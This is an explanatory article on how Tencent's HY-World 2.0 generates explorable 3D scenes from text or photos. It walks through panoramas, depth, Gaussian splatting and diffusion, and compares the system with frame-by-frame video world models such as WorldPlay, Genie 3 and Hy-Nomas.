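# How Tencent's HY-World 2.0 builds 3D scenes instead of video

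## What HY-World 2.0 is and the ideas it uses

HY-World 2.0 is a set of AI models that build three-dimensional scenes. Hunyuan, the AI group of the Chinese technology company Tencent, released it on 16 April 2026 and described it in a technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (2026). The system can turn a sentence or a single picture into a place, such as a street or a room, that a person can walk through on a screen. It can also turn several photos or a video of a real place into a 3D copy. In both cases, the result is a file of geometry and colour that an ordinary graphics program can draw from new viewpoints without running the AI models again.

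Tencent released HY-World 2.0 in stages. Its *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), lists what it released on 16 April: the technical report, some of the code, and the code and weights of one component, WorldMirror 2.0. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training. The models for building scenes from text followed in May. Tencent also put the system on the website of its Hunyuan 3D creation service, as CnTechPost reported in *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026).

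The team calls the two jobs world generation, which starts from text or one image, and world reconstruction, which starts from several images or a video. Generation requires the system to invent more. A video that shows every side of a real courtyard already records nearly all of it, so the system has to work out where everything stands. With a single photo of the courtyard's door, the system also has to make up the three walls outside the frame. The team notes that generators often lose geometric accuracy, while reconstruction methods cannot fill in what no camera saw. HY-World 2.0 combines the two by generating pictures of an imaginary place from many positions, then reconstructing the place as if those pictures were photographs.

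### From a picture to a place

The file formats and data structures in HY-World 2.0 are mostly different ways of recording a scene, and each leaves something out. An example scene is a small walled courtyard with a paved floor, a wooden door in the north wall, and a stone well that hides part of that wall.

A panorama is a picture of everything visible from one position, 360° around and 180° from straight up to straight down. It is usually flattened with an equirectangular projection, which works like a world map in that the column gives the compass direction and the row gives the angle up or down. This stretches the patch of sky directly overhead across the full width of the picture. The left and right edges show the same direction, so a door there appears as two halves at opposite ends. A more serious limit, as *HunyuanWorld 1.0* (2025) points out, is that a panorama lets a viewer turn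 on the spot but not walk. A step to the left should reveal a wall hidden behind a well, for example, but the panorama has no pixels for that wall.

A depth map has the same layout as the picture, but each pixel holds the distance from the camera to whatever that pixel shows, perhaps 4 metres for the door, less for the well, and no usable value for the sky. A laser scanner can measure these distances in a real courtyard, but an imaginary one has nothing to measure, so a neural network has to estimate them from the look of the image. These estimates have trouble with scale, because a full-size courtyard from 4 metres away and a tabletop model of it from 40 centimetres can give the same picture. The network may get the shape right but the size wrong, and HY-World 2.0 includes steps to bring separate depth maps onto a common scale.

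A camera pose is the position and orientation of the camera. Three numbers give its position, and three more give the direction it points and how it tilts. Software often uses four numbers for the rotation instead, which makes seven in total, and the HY-World team passes poses to one of its networks in this form.

With a depth map and a pose, a program can turn a picture into geometry. Suppose a photo is 1,000 pixels wide and the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels, which gives a 90° field of view. The door handle appears 250 pixels to the right of the centre, at a depth of 4 metres measured straight ahead. Its sideways offset is then 4 × 250 / 500 = 2 metres. So the handle is 4 metres in front of the camera and 2 metres to the right, and the pose converts this into a fixed spot in the courtyard. For any pixel $(u, v)$ with depth $d$, the position in space is

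$$X = R\,\bigl(d\,K^{-1}[u, v, 1]^\top\bigr) + t,$$

where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ is the camera's rotation and $t$ its position. Repeating this for every pixel gives a point cloud: a set of coloured points in space with no surface joining them.

The same calculation works backwards. If the camera moves 1 metre closer to the door, the handle is 3 metres ahead and still 2 metres to the right, so it should now appear 500 × 2 / 3, or about 333 pixels, right of the centre. HY-World 2.0 relies on this to draw the points it already has as a new camera would see them, and a generative model uses that incomplete drawing as a guide to produce a full picture.

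Point clouds work poorly for scenes that people walk around in. Up close, the door breaks into dots with gaps between them, and a character would fall through the floor. A mesh solves this by joining points into triangles. Two large triangles with a picture of planks on them make an acceptable door. Meshes are the standard geometry in game engines, which can draw triangles quickly and check whether a character has bumped into one. Getting a good mesh from a single picture is harder. A simple method lays a grid over the picture and pushes each corner of the grid out to its depth. At the rim of the well, the grid stretches from the stone to the wall behind, creating long, thin triangles where there is no real surface.

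3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) does without surfaces. In this method, from *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023), a scene consists of a large number of small, soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid, or Gaussian, has a centre, an opacity, a colour, and a covariance matrix, which is a compact way to write down its size, stretch and tilt. To colour one pixel, the renderer goes through the Gaussians along that line of sight from front to back and adds up

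$$c = \sum_k c_k\,\sigma_k\,T_k, \qquad T_{k+1} = T_k(1 - \sigma_k), \qquad T_1 = 1.$$

Here $c_k$ is the colour of the $k$-th Gaussian, $\sigma_k$ its opacity at that pixel, and $T_k$ the share of light that the Gaussians in front of it let through. If an ivy leaf with opacity 0.6 hangs in front of a door with opacity 0.9, the pixel is 60% leaf and 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% door, and the last 4% comes from whatever is behind the door.

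The Gaussians begin as the points of a point cloud. An optimiser then renders the scene from a pose for which it has a real or generated picture, compares the result with that picture, and adjusts the position, shape, opacity and colour of the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times and adds Gaussians where the detail is too coarse. Because each Gaussian is an ellipsoid that can be long and thin or almost flat, a modest number of them can represent a hinge or the edge of a plank. Gaussians don't provide a solid surface for a character to stand on, so HY-World 2.0 also derives a mesh from the finished Gaussians and uses it for collisions.

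### Where the pictures come from

All of these methods need starting pictures, but no photographs exist of an imaginary courtyard. HY-World 2.0 therefore generates its pictures with diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlay*, set out a form of this that current video models use. During training, the developers mix real data $z_0$ with random noise $z_1$ in some proportion $k$ between 0 and 1, so that the network sees

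$$z_k = (1-k)\,z_0 + k\,z_1.$$

The network has to predict $z_0 - z_1$, the direction from the noise to the data, and training penalises the squared error of its prediction. For example, if the data is a single number, 2, instead of an image, and the noise is −1, then the half-and-half mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is 3. Adding half of 3 to 0.5 gives the true value, 2.

To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions over several steps. It needs several because the early predictions are vague. Pure noise is consistent with almost any picture, and the range of possible pictures narrows as an image forms. A text prompt, a photo or a rough drawing of a point cloud can steer the result as an extra input. Given the prompt "a walled courtyard with a wooden door", a model trained on many pictures of courtyards and doors generates a new one that fits.

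Working on every pixel directly would be slow, so these models work on a latent, a compressed form of the image. An encoder turns the image into the latent and a decoder turns it back. Together they are called a variational autoencoder, or VAE. In the part of HY-World 2.0 that generates new views, the encoder shrinks both height and width by a factor of eight. An image of 800 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 100 by 60 positions, each with several numbers that describe the texture and colour of that patch. Video models usually compress across time as well. In WorldPlay, four latents decode into 16 frames of video. This saves a lot of computation but can lose fine detail when the camera moves fast, so the HY-World team chose not to compress over time in its view generator.

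### Three versions, two kinds of world model

Tencent had already tried two different ways of making worlds before version 2.0. It released the first system, which it now calls HY-World 1.0, on 26 July 2025, according to its repository page, *HunyuanWorld 1.0* (2025). That system generated a panorama with a diffusion model and split it into layers. In the courtyard, it would identify the well as an object, cut it out, and paint in the wall behind it. The sky would become a separate layer, a little farther away than anything else. The system then estimated depth for each layer and fitted a mesh to it. Because the well and the wall would have separate meshes, no false surface would have to stretch between them.

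The layers still came from a single viewpoint. *HunyuanWorld 1.0* addresses this with two additional models. One could replace the well with a complete 3D object, and the other, a video model called Voyager, could extend the scene along a camera path. However, The Decoder (2025) reported that the environments users could generate in the summer of 2025 were interactive 360° panoramas that did not yet allow full free movement.

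HY-World 1.5 came out in December 2025, according to the version history in T. K. Lin's KrASIA article *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*. *HY-World 1.5* faults the team's earlier system for a "lengthy offline generation process" and for the lack of real-time interaction. The team replaced it with WorldPlay, a video world model. WorldPlay takes the frames so far and the user's keyboard and mouse input, generates the next 16 frames (two-thirds of a second at 24 frames per second), and repeats. When the user walks towards the door, the model generates frames in which the door grows larger, without a stored 3D model of the courtyard. Sun and colleagues had the model look up earlier frames from nearby positions whose field of view overlaps with the new one, to keep the door the same when the user turns away and back again.

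The team calls these two approaches "offline" and "online", depending on when the generative model runs. An online video world model generates each frame as the user moves, since the frame depends on what the user has just done. An offline 3D world model generates the whole courtyard beforehand, and a conventional renderer then draws the view, so the place stays the same between visits and each further frame takes little computation. A character can still climb the steps and bump into the walls in real time, because the renderer and the collision mesh handle those interactions. However, an offline world can't produce a new street when the user reaches the edge of what the models made in advance.

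HY-World 2.0 is an offline 3D world model, so the version numbers are a little misleading. Lin presents the three releases as one line of progress, from early 3D scenes through real-time interaction to reusable assets. The technical report treats 1.0 and 1.5 as separate paradigms and presents 2.0 as an advance on 1.0. The report's account seems more accurate, because 2.0 keeps the panorama and stored geometry of 1.0 and drops real-time generation. It also adopts diffusion models from video generation, which have learned a good deal about how a place looks as a camera moves through it, and uses them to produce input for reconstruction.

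The term "world model" also has more than one meaning here. Sun and colleagues describe world models as systems that predict future states from current and past ones. WorldPlay fits that description because it predicts what the user will see next. HY-World 2.0 is a world model only in the looser sense of a generative system that produces an environment to move through. Once the courtyard is finished, none of HY-World 2.0's generative models predicts what would happen if somebody pushed the door.

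### The four stages

HY-World 2.0 generates a world in four stages. First, HY-Pano 2.0, a diffusion model, turns the prompt or photo into a panorama from a point near the middle of the courtyard, including the walls that the photo did not show. WorldNav, a planning program, then estimates the panorama's depth and uses it to build a point cloud and a rough mesh. It plans camera routes around the well, across the paving to the far corners, and up for a view from above, but not through the shut door. In the third stage, WorldStereo 2.0, a video diffusion model that the team adapted, generates keyframes along those routes. Keyframes are separate, widely spaced views, and here they show areas hidden from the panorama's viewpoint, such as the back of the well and the wall behind it. The model uses the point cloud and its earlier keyframes to keep the well's stones the same from every side. In the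 last stage, WorldMirror 2.0, which also handles reconstruction from real photos, estimates depth for a selection of the keyframes in a single pass through the network. The system fits those depths to the panorama's point cloud and merges them into one larger cloud. It then trains Gaussians on the panorama and keyframes until they reproduce the courtyard, and finally extracts the mesh that stops a visitor from walking through the walls.

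## How a stored 3D scene differs from video generated frame by frame

When a user in the finished courtyard presses a key to step forward, the engine works out the new camera pose, checks it against the collision mesh, and draws the stored Gaussians from there. With $S$ for the stored scene, $P_t$ for the pose and $a_t$ for the user's action at time $t$, the calculation is

$$P_t = \mathrm{move}(P_{t-1}, a_t, S), \qquad x_t = \mathrm{render}(S, P_t).$$

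The picture $x_t$ depends only on the scene and the current pose. What the user saw a minute ago has no effect on it.

A video world model has no $S$. For WorldPlay, Sun and colleagues write the generation of each 16-frame chunk as

$$x_t \sim p_\theta(x_t \mid O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, a_t, c).$$

Here $O_{t-1}$ stands for the past frames, $A_{t-1}$ for the past actions, and $c$ for the text or image that describes the world. The $\sim$ sign means the network draws a sample, starting from random noise, so the same inputs can produce different frames. Apart from $c$ and the actions, the frames are the only record of this particular courtyard.

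### Turning away from a door and back

Suppose the user faces the courtyard door from the earlier example, with the handle 250 pixels right of the centre. The user turns to the south wall, looks at it for 20 seconds, and turns back.

In the engine, the door's Gaussians stay in memory with the same positions and colours while the door is out of view. When the camera returns to its first pose, the renderer uses the same Gaussians and the same pose as before, so the handle appears at 250 pixels again, with the same planks around it. The result would be the same after a year, because the renderer calculates the image from those two inputs. If the user stops turning 1° too early or too late, the handle appears about 11 pixels away, which is the correct position for that angle.

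In WorldPlay, those 20 seconds are 480 frames, or 30 chunks. For each new chunk, the system gives the network two sets of earlier chunks. The first is the most recent chunks, which keep the motion smooth but by now probably show only the south wall. The second is older chunks that the system looks up by camera position and field of view, and any picture of the door has to come from these.

The lookup needs exact camera positions, which key presses alone don't supply, so WorldPlay also converts the user's input into camera poses. WorldPlay uses a transformer, a type of network that tends to give less weight to frames from long ago, so it labels the retrieved frames as if they were recent. The network then generates a door from noise, using the old door as a guide. Its training makes the new door likely to match the old one closely, but no step guarantees that it will.

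Sun and colleagues point out that the lookup's reliance on overlapping fields of view is a weakness when something blocks the view. In the courtyard, a frame from behind the well could count as a view of the door because the camera faced the door, even though the frame shows mostly stone.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, also generates its frames one after another from earlier frames and the user's input. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, put its visual memory at up to one minute and call its consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it arose in training without an explicit 3D representation. According to Google DeepMind's product page for the model, *Create your own worlds*, the memory also covers some of the user's own changes. If the user opens a door and looks away for 20 seconds, the door should still be there and still be open. Looking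 away for two minutes would exceed the stated limit.

### Tencent's comparison with video models

The model card of *HY-World 2.0* includes a table comparing the system with video world models, and the text names Genie 3, Cosmos and WorldPlay as examples. The rows on duration, 3D consistency, latency and cost can be checked against published figures. The rows on editing, physics, lighting and engine import depend on what a game engine can do with the files.

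Three newer releases belong in the comparison. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google was giving paying subscribers in the United States access to a prototype that runs on Genie 3. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor on 27 October. *Hy-Nomas* (Chen, Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open video model with eight billion parameters that another Tencent team released the same month.

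Two of the session lengths below come from press coverage. The Project Genie limit is from eWeek's *Google’s Project Genie Opens Interactive AI-Generated Worlds*. The Genie 4 figure is from The Verge, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* ("Google's world model Genie 4 seems very strong, but can only last 2 minutes?", 2026).

| System | Date | Length of a session | Picture and hardware |
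|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | a few minutes | 720p, 24 frames per second |
| WorldPlay | December 2025 | about 30 seconds | 720p, 24 frames per second, eight H800 GPUs |
| Project Genie | January 2026 | 60 seconds | runs on Genie 3 |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | up to two minutes | adds sound |
| Hy-Nomas | October 2026 | 100 seconds in one example | 1280 × 704, 24 frames per second, one RTX 4090 |

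Tencent lists the playable duration of video models as "Limited (typically 1 min)" and that of its own scenes as unlimited. One minute is correct for Project Genie, but too low for Genie 3 itself and too high for Tencent's WorldPlay. The contrast still holds, because a stored scene allows an hour of continuous play and none of these systems does. But "unlimited" applies only to time, not to the area a user can explore.

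Genie 3 generates frames while the user steers, so nobody knows at the start what the tenth second will show. A video generator such as Google's Veo instead turns a prompt into a finished clip. Some press reports misleadingly describe Genie 3 as a system that makes short videos. The description may come from Project Genie, which has the 60-second limit and lets people download videos of their sessions.

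For **3D consistency**, Tencent's entry for video models is "No", with a note about flickering and artefacts. This is hard to reconcile with WorldPlay, which Sun and colleagues present as a model with long-term geometric consistency. Tengfei Wang is a corresponding author of that paper and the contact for HY-World 2.0.

Sun and colleagues measured the consistency by sending the camera along a path and back again. They compared each frame on the return journey with the matching frame from the way out. These tests ran for at least 250 frames, a little over ten seconds at 24 frames per second. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

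$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. WorldPlay scored 18.94 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 levels out of 255. Matrix-Game 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Skywork that lacks this kind of memory, scored 9.57, or about 85 levels. Skywork has since reached version 3.5, released in July 2026, so that result describes an old model. A renderer that returned to exactly the same pose in a static scene would have no error at all.

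Part of WorldPlay's error probably comes from the camera pointing in the wrong direction. In the same tests, the generated view differed from the requested direction by 0.332, or about 19° if the figure is in radians. A door that is preserved perfectly still produces a large pixel error when it appears in the wrong part of the picture.

The test also gives some idea of how much the memory helps. In a version without the final training step, giving the old frames new time labels raised the score from 14.03 to 16.27. The final step, which Sun and colleagues call context forcing, raised it to 18.94. They train a fast network to imitate a slower one and give both networks matching frames from memory.

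Gen3C, a video model that keeps a 3D record of what it has generated, scored only 15.37. Sun and colleagues attribute this to errors in its estimated depth. Stored geometry alone therefore doesn't make a video model consistent, and poor geometry can introduce errors into the video.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with human judges. They wrote 60 scenarios, each with a distinctive object such as a red toolbox on a workbench, and moved the camera away and back four times. Against Genie 3, the judges preferred Hy-Nomas in 13.3% of cases, preferred Genie 3 in 30.0%, and called 56.7% a tie. A tie could mean that both models preserved the object or that both changed it. Hy-Nomas did much better against LingBot-World v2, winning 58.3% of cases and losing 1.7%. In one example, LingBot-World v2 showed the closed toolbox as open when the camera returned.

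For video models, "often consistent over tens of seconds, but not guaranteed" would be a fairer entry than "No." Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift over time in its latest model, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

**Latency.** Tencent says video models have "high latency", while its own scenes render in real time on consumer GPUs. Video models can reach ordinary video frame rates. Google DeepMind gives 20 to 24 frames per second for Genie 3, and WorldPlay reaches 24. WorldPlay ran at 2.8 frames per second before Sun and colleagues split the work across GPUs, used lower-precision numbers, and streamed frames to the user while the decoder was still working on the rest of that chunk of video. Running at 24 frames per second requires eight Nvidia H800 data-centre GPUs.

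Frame rate is also different from response time. A key press that arrives just after WorldPlay has started a chunk can't affect the picture until the next chunk, which suggests a worst-case delay of at least two-thirds of a second. eWeek lists delayed controls among Project Genie's known limitations. So Tencent's entry is right about response time but out of date about frame rate. The engine can respond with less work because it needs only a new pose and a redraw.

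The cost row in the card's comparison holds up best. It lists video costs as accumulating "with every interaction", while a stored 3D scene has a one-time generation cost and almost no rendering cost. One minute of WorldPlay is 1,440 frames, or 90 chunks, and each chunk takes four denoising steps. The system therefore runs 360 steps a minute across eight GPUs, so an hour of play for one user takes eight GPU-hours. However, the computation grows with time rather than with interactions, because even a user who stands still needs 24 new frames a second.

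The stored scene is cheaper overall if people use it for long enough. If building it costs $F$, an hour of generated video costs $v$ and an hour of rendering costs $r$, the stored scene becomes cheaper after $F/(v-r)$ hours. A game level that thousands of people visit will pass that point easily, but a place that one person wants to see for 20 seconds may not.

### A wrong wall stays wrong

The out-and-back tests measure only whether a scene is consistent with itself, so a stored scene can pass them perfectly without matching the prompt, the photo or the real place.

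Suppose the depth network puts the door handle 5 metres ahead when the real distance is 4. The handle appears 250 pixels right of the centre in the photo, so the program places it 5 × 250 / 500 = 2.5 metres to the right instead of 2. The picture is still correct from the original viewpoint, because 500 × 2.5 / 5 is also 250. After a step of 1 metre towards the door, the handle should appear at about 333 pixels, but the engine draws it at 500 × 2.5 / 4, or about 313. The engine will repeat this error on every visit and whenever the user turns away and back.

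When HY-World 2.0 invents the courtyard walls that a photo doesn't show, it might put a window where the real courtyard has a gate. The window will then appear in the same place from every viewpoint, so a visitor who doesn't know the courtyard can't spot the mistake. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to train a robot for that particular courtyard, though it matters little for a fantasy game.

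Video models aren't more faithful in this respect. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 can't reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy. A video model's errors may also change between visits, so the courtyard could have a gate on one visit and a window on the next. A stored scene keeps the same error until someone corrects it, and the correction then stays in the scene.

### What a static scene lacks

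If the camera stays still, $\mathrm{render}(S, P_t)$ returns the same picture for every frame. The water in the well doesn't ripple, the ivy doesn't move in the wind, and a cat in the original photo stays in one pose. A game developer can add moving water or a walking cat, but has to supply each one separately.

A video model generates motion along with the rest of the scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe Genie 3's worlds as "far more dynamic and rich" than those made with Gaussian splatting, because the model creates them frame by frame. Their examples include water, changing light and animals. The user can also type prompts for what they call promptable world events, such as a change in the weather or a new character. If the user asks for rain in the courtyard, the model generates frames with rain, and nobody has to program it. WorldPlay accepts similar prompts while it runs.

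Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the character an agent controls in Genie 3 has a narrow range of actions, even though a text prompt can change almost anything around it. Genie 3 also has trouble with several independent characters in the same place, and readable text often appears only if the user included it in the description.

Genie 4 extends frame-by-frame generation. Hadsell and colleagues list its features as sound, advanced physics, natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. 凤凰网 describes one Gemini model planning events while the world runs. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should turn on, and the people in the kitchen should react. A model that only generates the next frame can easily break this chain of cause and effect. Few people can test this so far. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds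 that sound and move*, reported that Google had opened the model only to selected testers, whereas 凤凰网 described a gradual rollout to subscribers.

Hy-Nomas focuses on actions the user describes in ordinary words. In one test, a robot gripper has to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. The user gives an instruction or a camera movement, a language model rewrites it as a detailed description, and the video model generates the next segment. Chen and colleagues found that early versions tended to repeat old actions because the network still had access to earlier instructions. If the user had once typed "open the door", the door might open again later. They mostly fixed this by separating scene descriptions, which remain available to later segments, from actions, which the network receives only during their own part of the video.

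In human comparisons of how well models follow text instructions, Hy-Nomas beat Alibaba's Happy Oyster in 65% of cases and LingBot-World v2 in 75%. Its 100-second example used at most 20.53 GiB of memory, which fits on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, though this doesn't indicate how fast it runs. The example's seven segments averaged about 14 seconds each, so interaction is slower than in WorldPlay, where the user can change direction every two-thirds of a second.

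Neither a stored scene nor a memory of old frames can account for changes that happen out of sight. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who leaves a room for ten minutes. When the user returns, the clock on the wall should look the same but show a later time. A model that retrieves an old frame of the clock will tend to reproduce the old time, and a static Gaussian scene will certainly show the old time. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate program could record where the clock is, calculate the new time, and pass it to the video model along with an old picture. A game engine already tracks and updates objects in this way if a developer has programmed them.

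### Video generation inside HY-World 2.0

The suggestion about the clock would give a video model some of an engine's stored state. Other projects also combine the two approaches. Gen3C renders its 3D record from each new viewpoint to guide the next frames, and Sun and colleagues used a separate reconstruction model to turn WorldPlay videos into point clouds.

HY-World 2.0 also uses video generation, but only to build the 3D scene. A video diffusion model, WorldStereo 2.0, generates views that the panorama lacks, and the system turns them into geometry. After that, the system no longer needs the model, and the user's computer never runs it. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, credits video diffusion models with much of the improvement over version 1.0, both in picture quality and in how far a user can walk.

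HY-World 2.0 therefore also has the problem of turning away from the door and back, but it arises while the system is building the scene. WorldStereo 2.0 may generate views of the well from the north on one camera route and from the south on another, and the stones have to be the same both times. If they aren't, the reconstruction has to produce one set of Gaussians from conflicting pictures. The result is usually a compromise, such as a blurred patch of stone, that every visitor to the courtyard will see.

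## Turning a prompt or a photo into a full panorama

HY-World 2.0 starts with a panorama because the views it generates later must be consistent with each other. A model that draws the whole courtyard in one picture can keep the stone and the direction of the sunlight the same on all four walls. The panorama also gives prompts and photos a common format, so the later stages handle both the same way.

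*HunyuanWorld 1.0* adds that scanned or modelled 3D scenes are scarce as training data, while ordinary images are plentiful. The team therefore uses an image model to generate the place and works out the third dimension afterwards. In *Zero to Four Views*, Hong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use panoramas in a similar way for films made with AI. They take the background of each shot from one panorama of the room, so the room stays the same when the camera cuts to the opposite angle.

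The panorama still lacks everything hidden from its single viewpoint. If the courtyard's well is 1 metre wide and stands 2 metres from the camera, it hides a strip about 2 metres wide on a wall 4 metres away. When the HY-World team trained Gaussians only on views cut from the panorama, the resulting scenes had large holes.

### Calculating where a photo belongs

A square photo with a 90° field of view covers one-sixth of the sphere around the camera, like one face of a cube. The model has to invent the other five-sixths. The photo's position and size within the panorama also have to be determined.

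Version 1.0 calculated this. For a level camera with focal length $f$, a pixel $u$ to the right of the photo's centre and $v$ above it lies in the direction

$$\lambda = \arctan\frac{u}{f}, \qquad \varphi = \arctan\frac{v}{\sqrt{u^2+f^2}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the angle to the right and $\varphi$ the angle upwards. The door handle from the earlier example, with $u = 250$ and $f = 500$, is 26.6° to the right. In a panorama 3,600 pixels wide, that is 266 pixels from the centre. If the top of the wall runs straight across the photo 250 pixels above the centre, it is 26.6° up in the middle and only 19.5° up at the photo's edge. The straight line therefore becomes an arc, as the equirectangular layout requires.

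The calculation depends on $f$, which many pictures don't include. Version 1.0 estimated it with a pre-trained network, such as MoGe or UniK3D. If the estimate is 700 instead of 500, the photo appears to cover 71° rather than 90°, and the handle moves to 19.7°. The model then has to build the rest of the courtyard around a north wall that is too narrow. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, attributes visible distortion in the older system to this dependence on camera data.

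Version 1.0 then encoded the mostly empty panorama as a latent and gave it to the diffusion model together with the noise and a text description. With a plain caption such as "a courtyard with a stone well", the model might add a second well behind the camera. *HunyuanWorld 1.0* describes preventing this with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. This second model lists the prominent objects in the photo as things to avoid repeating, then writes a description of the whole imagined surroundings.

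### Letting attention find the place

HY-Pano 2.0 leaves out the projection. It encodes the photo without warping it and divides the result into tokens, the small units that a transformer processes. The noisy panorama supplies more tokens, and the model joins the two sets into one sequence. In each attention layer, token $i$ receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

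The network calculates the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens using learned weights, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$ and in $k$. The more closely $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the more token $j$ contributes to the result for token $i$. A panorama token where the door is forming can therefore draw heavily on the photo tokens that show the door, even though the door is in a different position in each picture.

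The network has to learn from examples how much the top of a wall should bend, because nobody programs the arctangents into it. Such examples are easy to make, since a program can cut an ordinary perspective view out of any panorama. Hong and colleagues trained their own model on these pairs of views and panoramas.

The team calls this approach "geometry-free". Users don't need to supply a focal length, and the approach suits paintings and cropped screenshots, which may have no camera data. The only input in the model card's example code is one image file.

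However, the network still has to estimate the field of view, and the estimate no longer appears as a number that someone could check. In version 1.0, a developer who knew the camera's focal length could in principle have used it instead of the estimate. Version 1.0's projection also gave the model the exact position of each part of the photo. HY-Pano 2.0 redraws the door along with everything else, and only its training keeps the new door close to the original in position, size and detail.

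Hong and colleagues show that models using the same kind of token sequence can put the photo in the wrong position. Rotating a panorama about the vertical axis only shifts it sideways, and nothing in the photo indicates how far it should shift. Their version of an earlier model, 360Anything, put the photo at varying compass directions. Their own model sometimes does this too, even though they left a small share of its training panoramas unrotated to teach it to centre the front view. They didn't test HY-Pano 2.0.

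A sideways shift matters little in an invented courtyard, because the whole scene rotates together. It matters more if the door has to line up with an existing map. For those cases, Hong and colleagues offer a variant that adds each photo's direction to the position labels of its tokens, so the user can choose where the photo appears. Getting the door's angular size wrong would be a more serious error for HY-World 2.0, because the later stages take their geometry from the panorama.

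### Joining the left and right edges

If the door is in the centre of the panorama, the left and right edges meet in the middle of the south wall, but an ordinary image model treats them as far apart. *PanoWorld* (2026), which describes a panorama generator for whole houses, shows failures from a version that didn't correct for this. Wall patterns broke at the join, furniture edges didn't meet, and the lighting changed abruptly.

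HY-Pano 2.0 makes two repairs. The first is circular padding, which it applies to the latent during denoising. It copies a strip from the left edge and attaches it beyond the right edge, and vice versa, so that when the model works on the last columns of the south wall, it has the wall's continuation beside them. Version 1.0 already used a form of circular padding.

The decoder then turns the padded latent into a picture slightly wider than 360°, in which the strips around the join appear twice. The two copies can differ a little because the decoder has different surroundings for each. The second repair blends them pixel by pixel:

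$$p(s) = (1-s)\,p_A + s\,p_B,$$

with $s$ rising from 0 to 1 across the strip. If a stone has brightness 120 in one copy and 130 in the other, it gets 125 in the middle of the strip. This works for small differences in colour. If the top of the wall is at two different heights, however, blending produces two faint edges, so the padding has to get the shapes to agree first.

The layout also distorts the top and bottom of the image. At an angle $\varphi$ above or below the horizon, it stretches things sideways by a factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, which is 2 at 60° and almost 6 at 80°. Image models learn mostly from ordinary photos, which don't have this distortion.

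*Squaring-the-Sphere* (Zuo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later Tencent project, changes the layout for this reason. It keeps the geometry-free treatment of the photo but has the model draw the faces of a cube. The four side faces sit in a row. Each has the adjoining half of the top face above it, turned to line up with it, and half of the bottom face below it. The sheet has the same area as an equirectangular picture at the same resolution. It shows the top and bottom twice, so a program blends the copies after generation and converts the result back to a standard panorama. Zuo and colleagues report better quality than with the equirectangular layout, while the model calculates only 75% of the attention links between panorama tokens.

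### Training pictures

Tencent trained HY-Pano 2.0 on real panoramas and on scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine. The real panoramas provide examples of natural light and texture, and the rendered scenes add imaginary places. The technical report gives no count for either. For comparison, Hong and colleagues used 97,190 panoramas, about two-thirds of them from one dataset, Structured3D.

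The team built on the filtering process from version 1.0, in which software graded each panorama on factors such as watermarks, sharpness and distortion, and discarded the poor ones. Expert annotators then checked the rest for visible seams, cramped spaces, repeated objects and malformed people. For version 2.0, the team paid particular attention to bad stitching and visible camera equipment. A 360° camera often photographs its own stand, and a model trained on many such pictures could learn to add a tripod to the courtyard.

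Captions were another problem for version 1.0, because vision-language models tended to describe panoramas too briefly, or to repeat themselves and mention things that weren't there. The team used one model to write detailed descriptions and a language model to condense them into captions of various lengths, then had people check the results. Since users don't write prompts in the style of these captions, version 1.0 also used a language model to translate Chinese prompts and add detail before generation.

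### How good the panoramas are

The HY-World team compared HY-Pano 2.0 with version 1.0 and four outside models: DiT360 and Matrix3D for text, and CubeDiff and GenEx for photos. The table shows the higher of the two outside scores on each measure for each kind of input. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Measure | Text: best outside model | Text: 1.0 | Text: 2.0 | Photo: best outside model | Photo: 1.0 | Photo: 2.0 |
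|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the input (CLIP) | 0.248 | 0.250 | **0.258** | 0.831 | 0.831 | **0.844** |
| Quality, perspective views | 3.788 | 3.992 | **4.103** | 2.938 | 3.317 | **4.026** |
| Quality, flat panorama | 4.436 | **4.493** | 4.403 | 3.868 | 4.076 | **4.277** |
| Aesthetics, perspective views | 2.882 | **3.404** | 3.376 | 2.445 | 2.638 | **3.208** |
| Aesthetics, flat panorama | 4.072 | 4.186 | **4.247** | 3.646 | 3.767 | **4.056** |

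CLIP is a network that turns text and images into vectors, and its score measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The text test compares the panorama with the prompt, and the photo test compares it with the photo. The other four rows come from Q-Align, a multimodal model trained to imitate human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated both the flat panorama and 12 ordinary perspective views cut from it. The perspective scores are probably more useful, because people see the scene in perspective and the later stages also work from perspective views.

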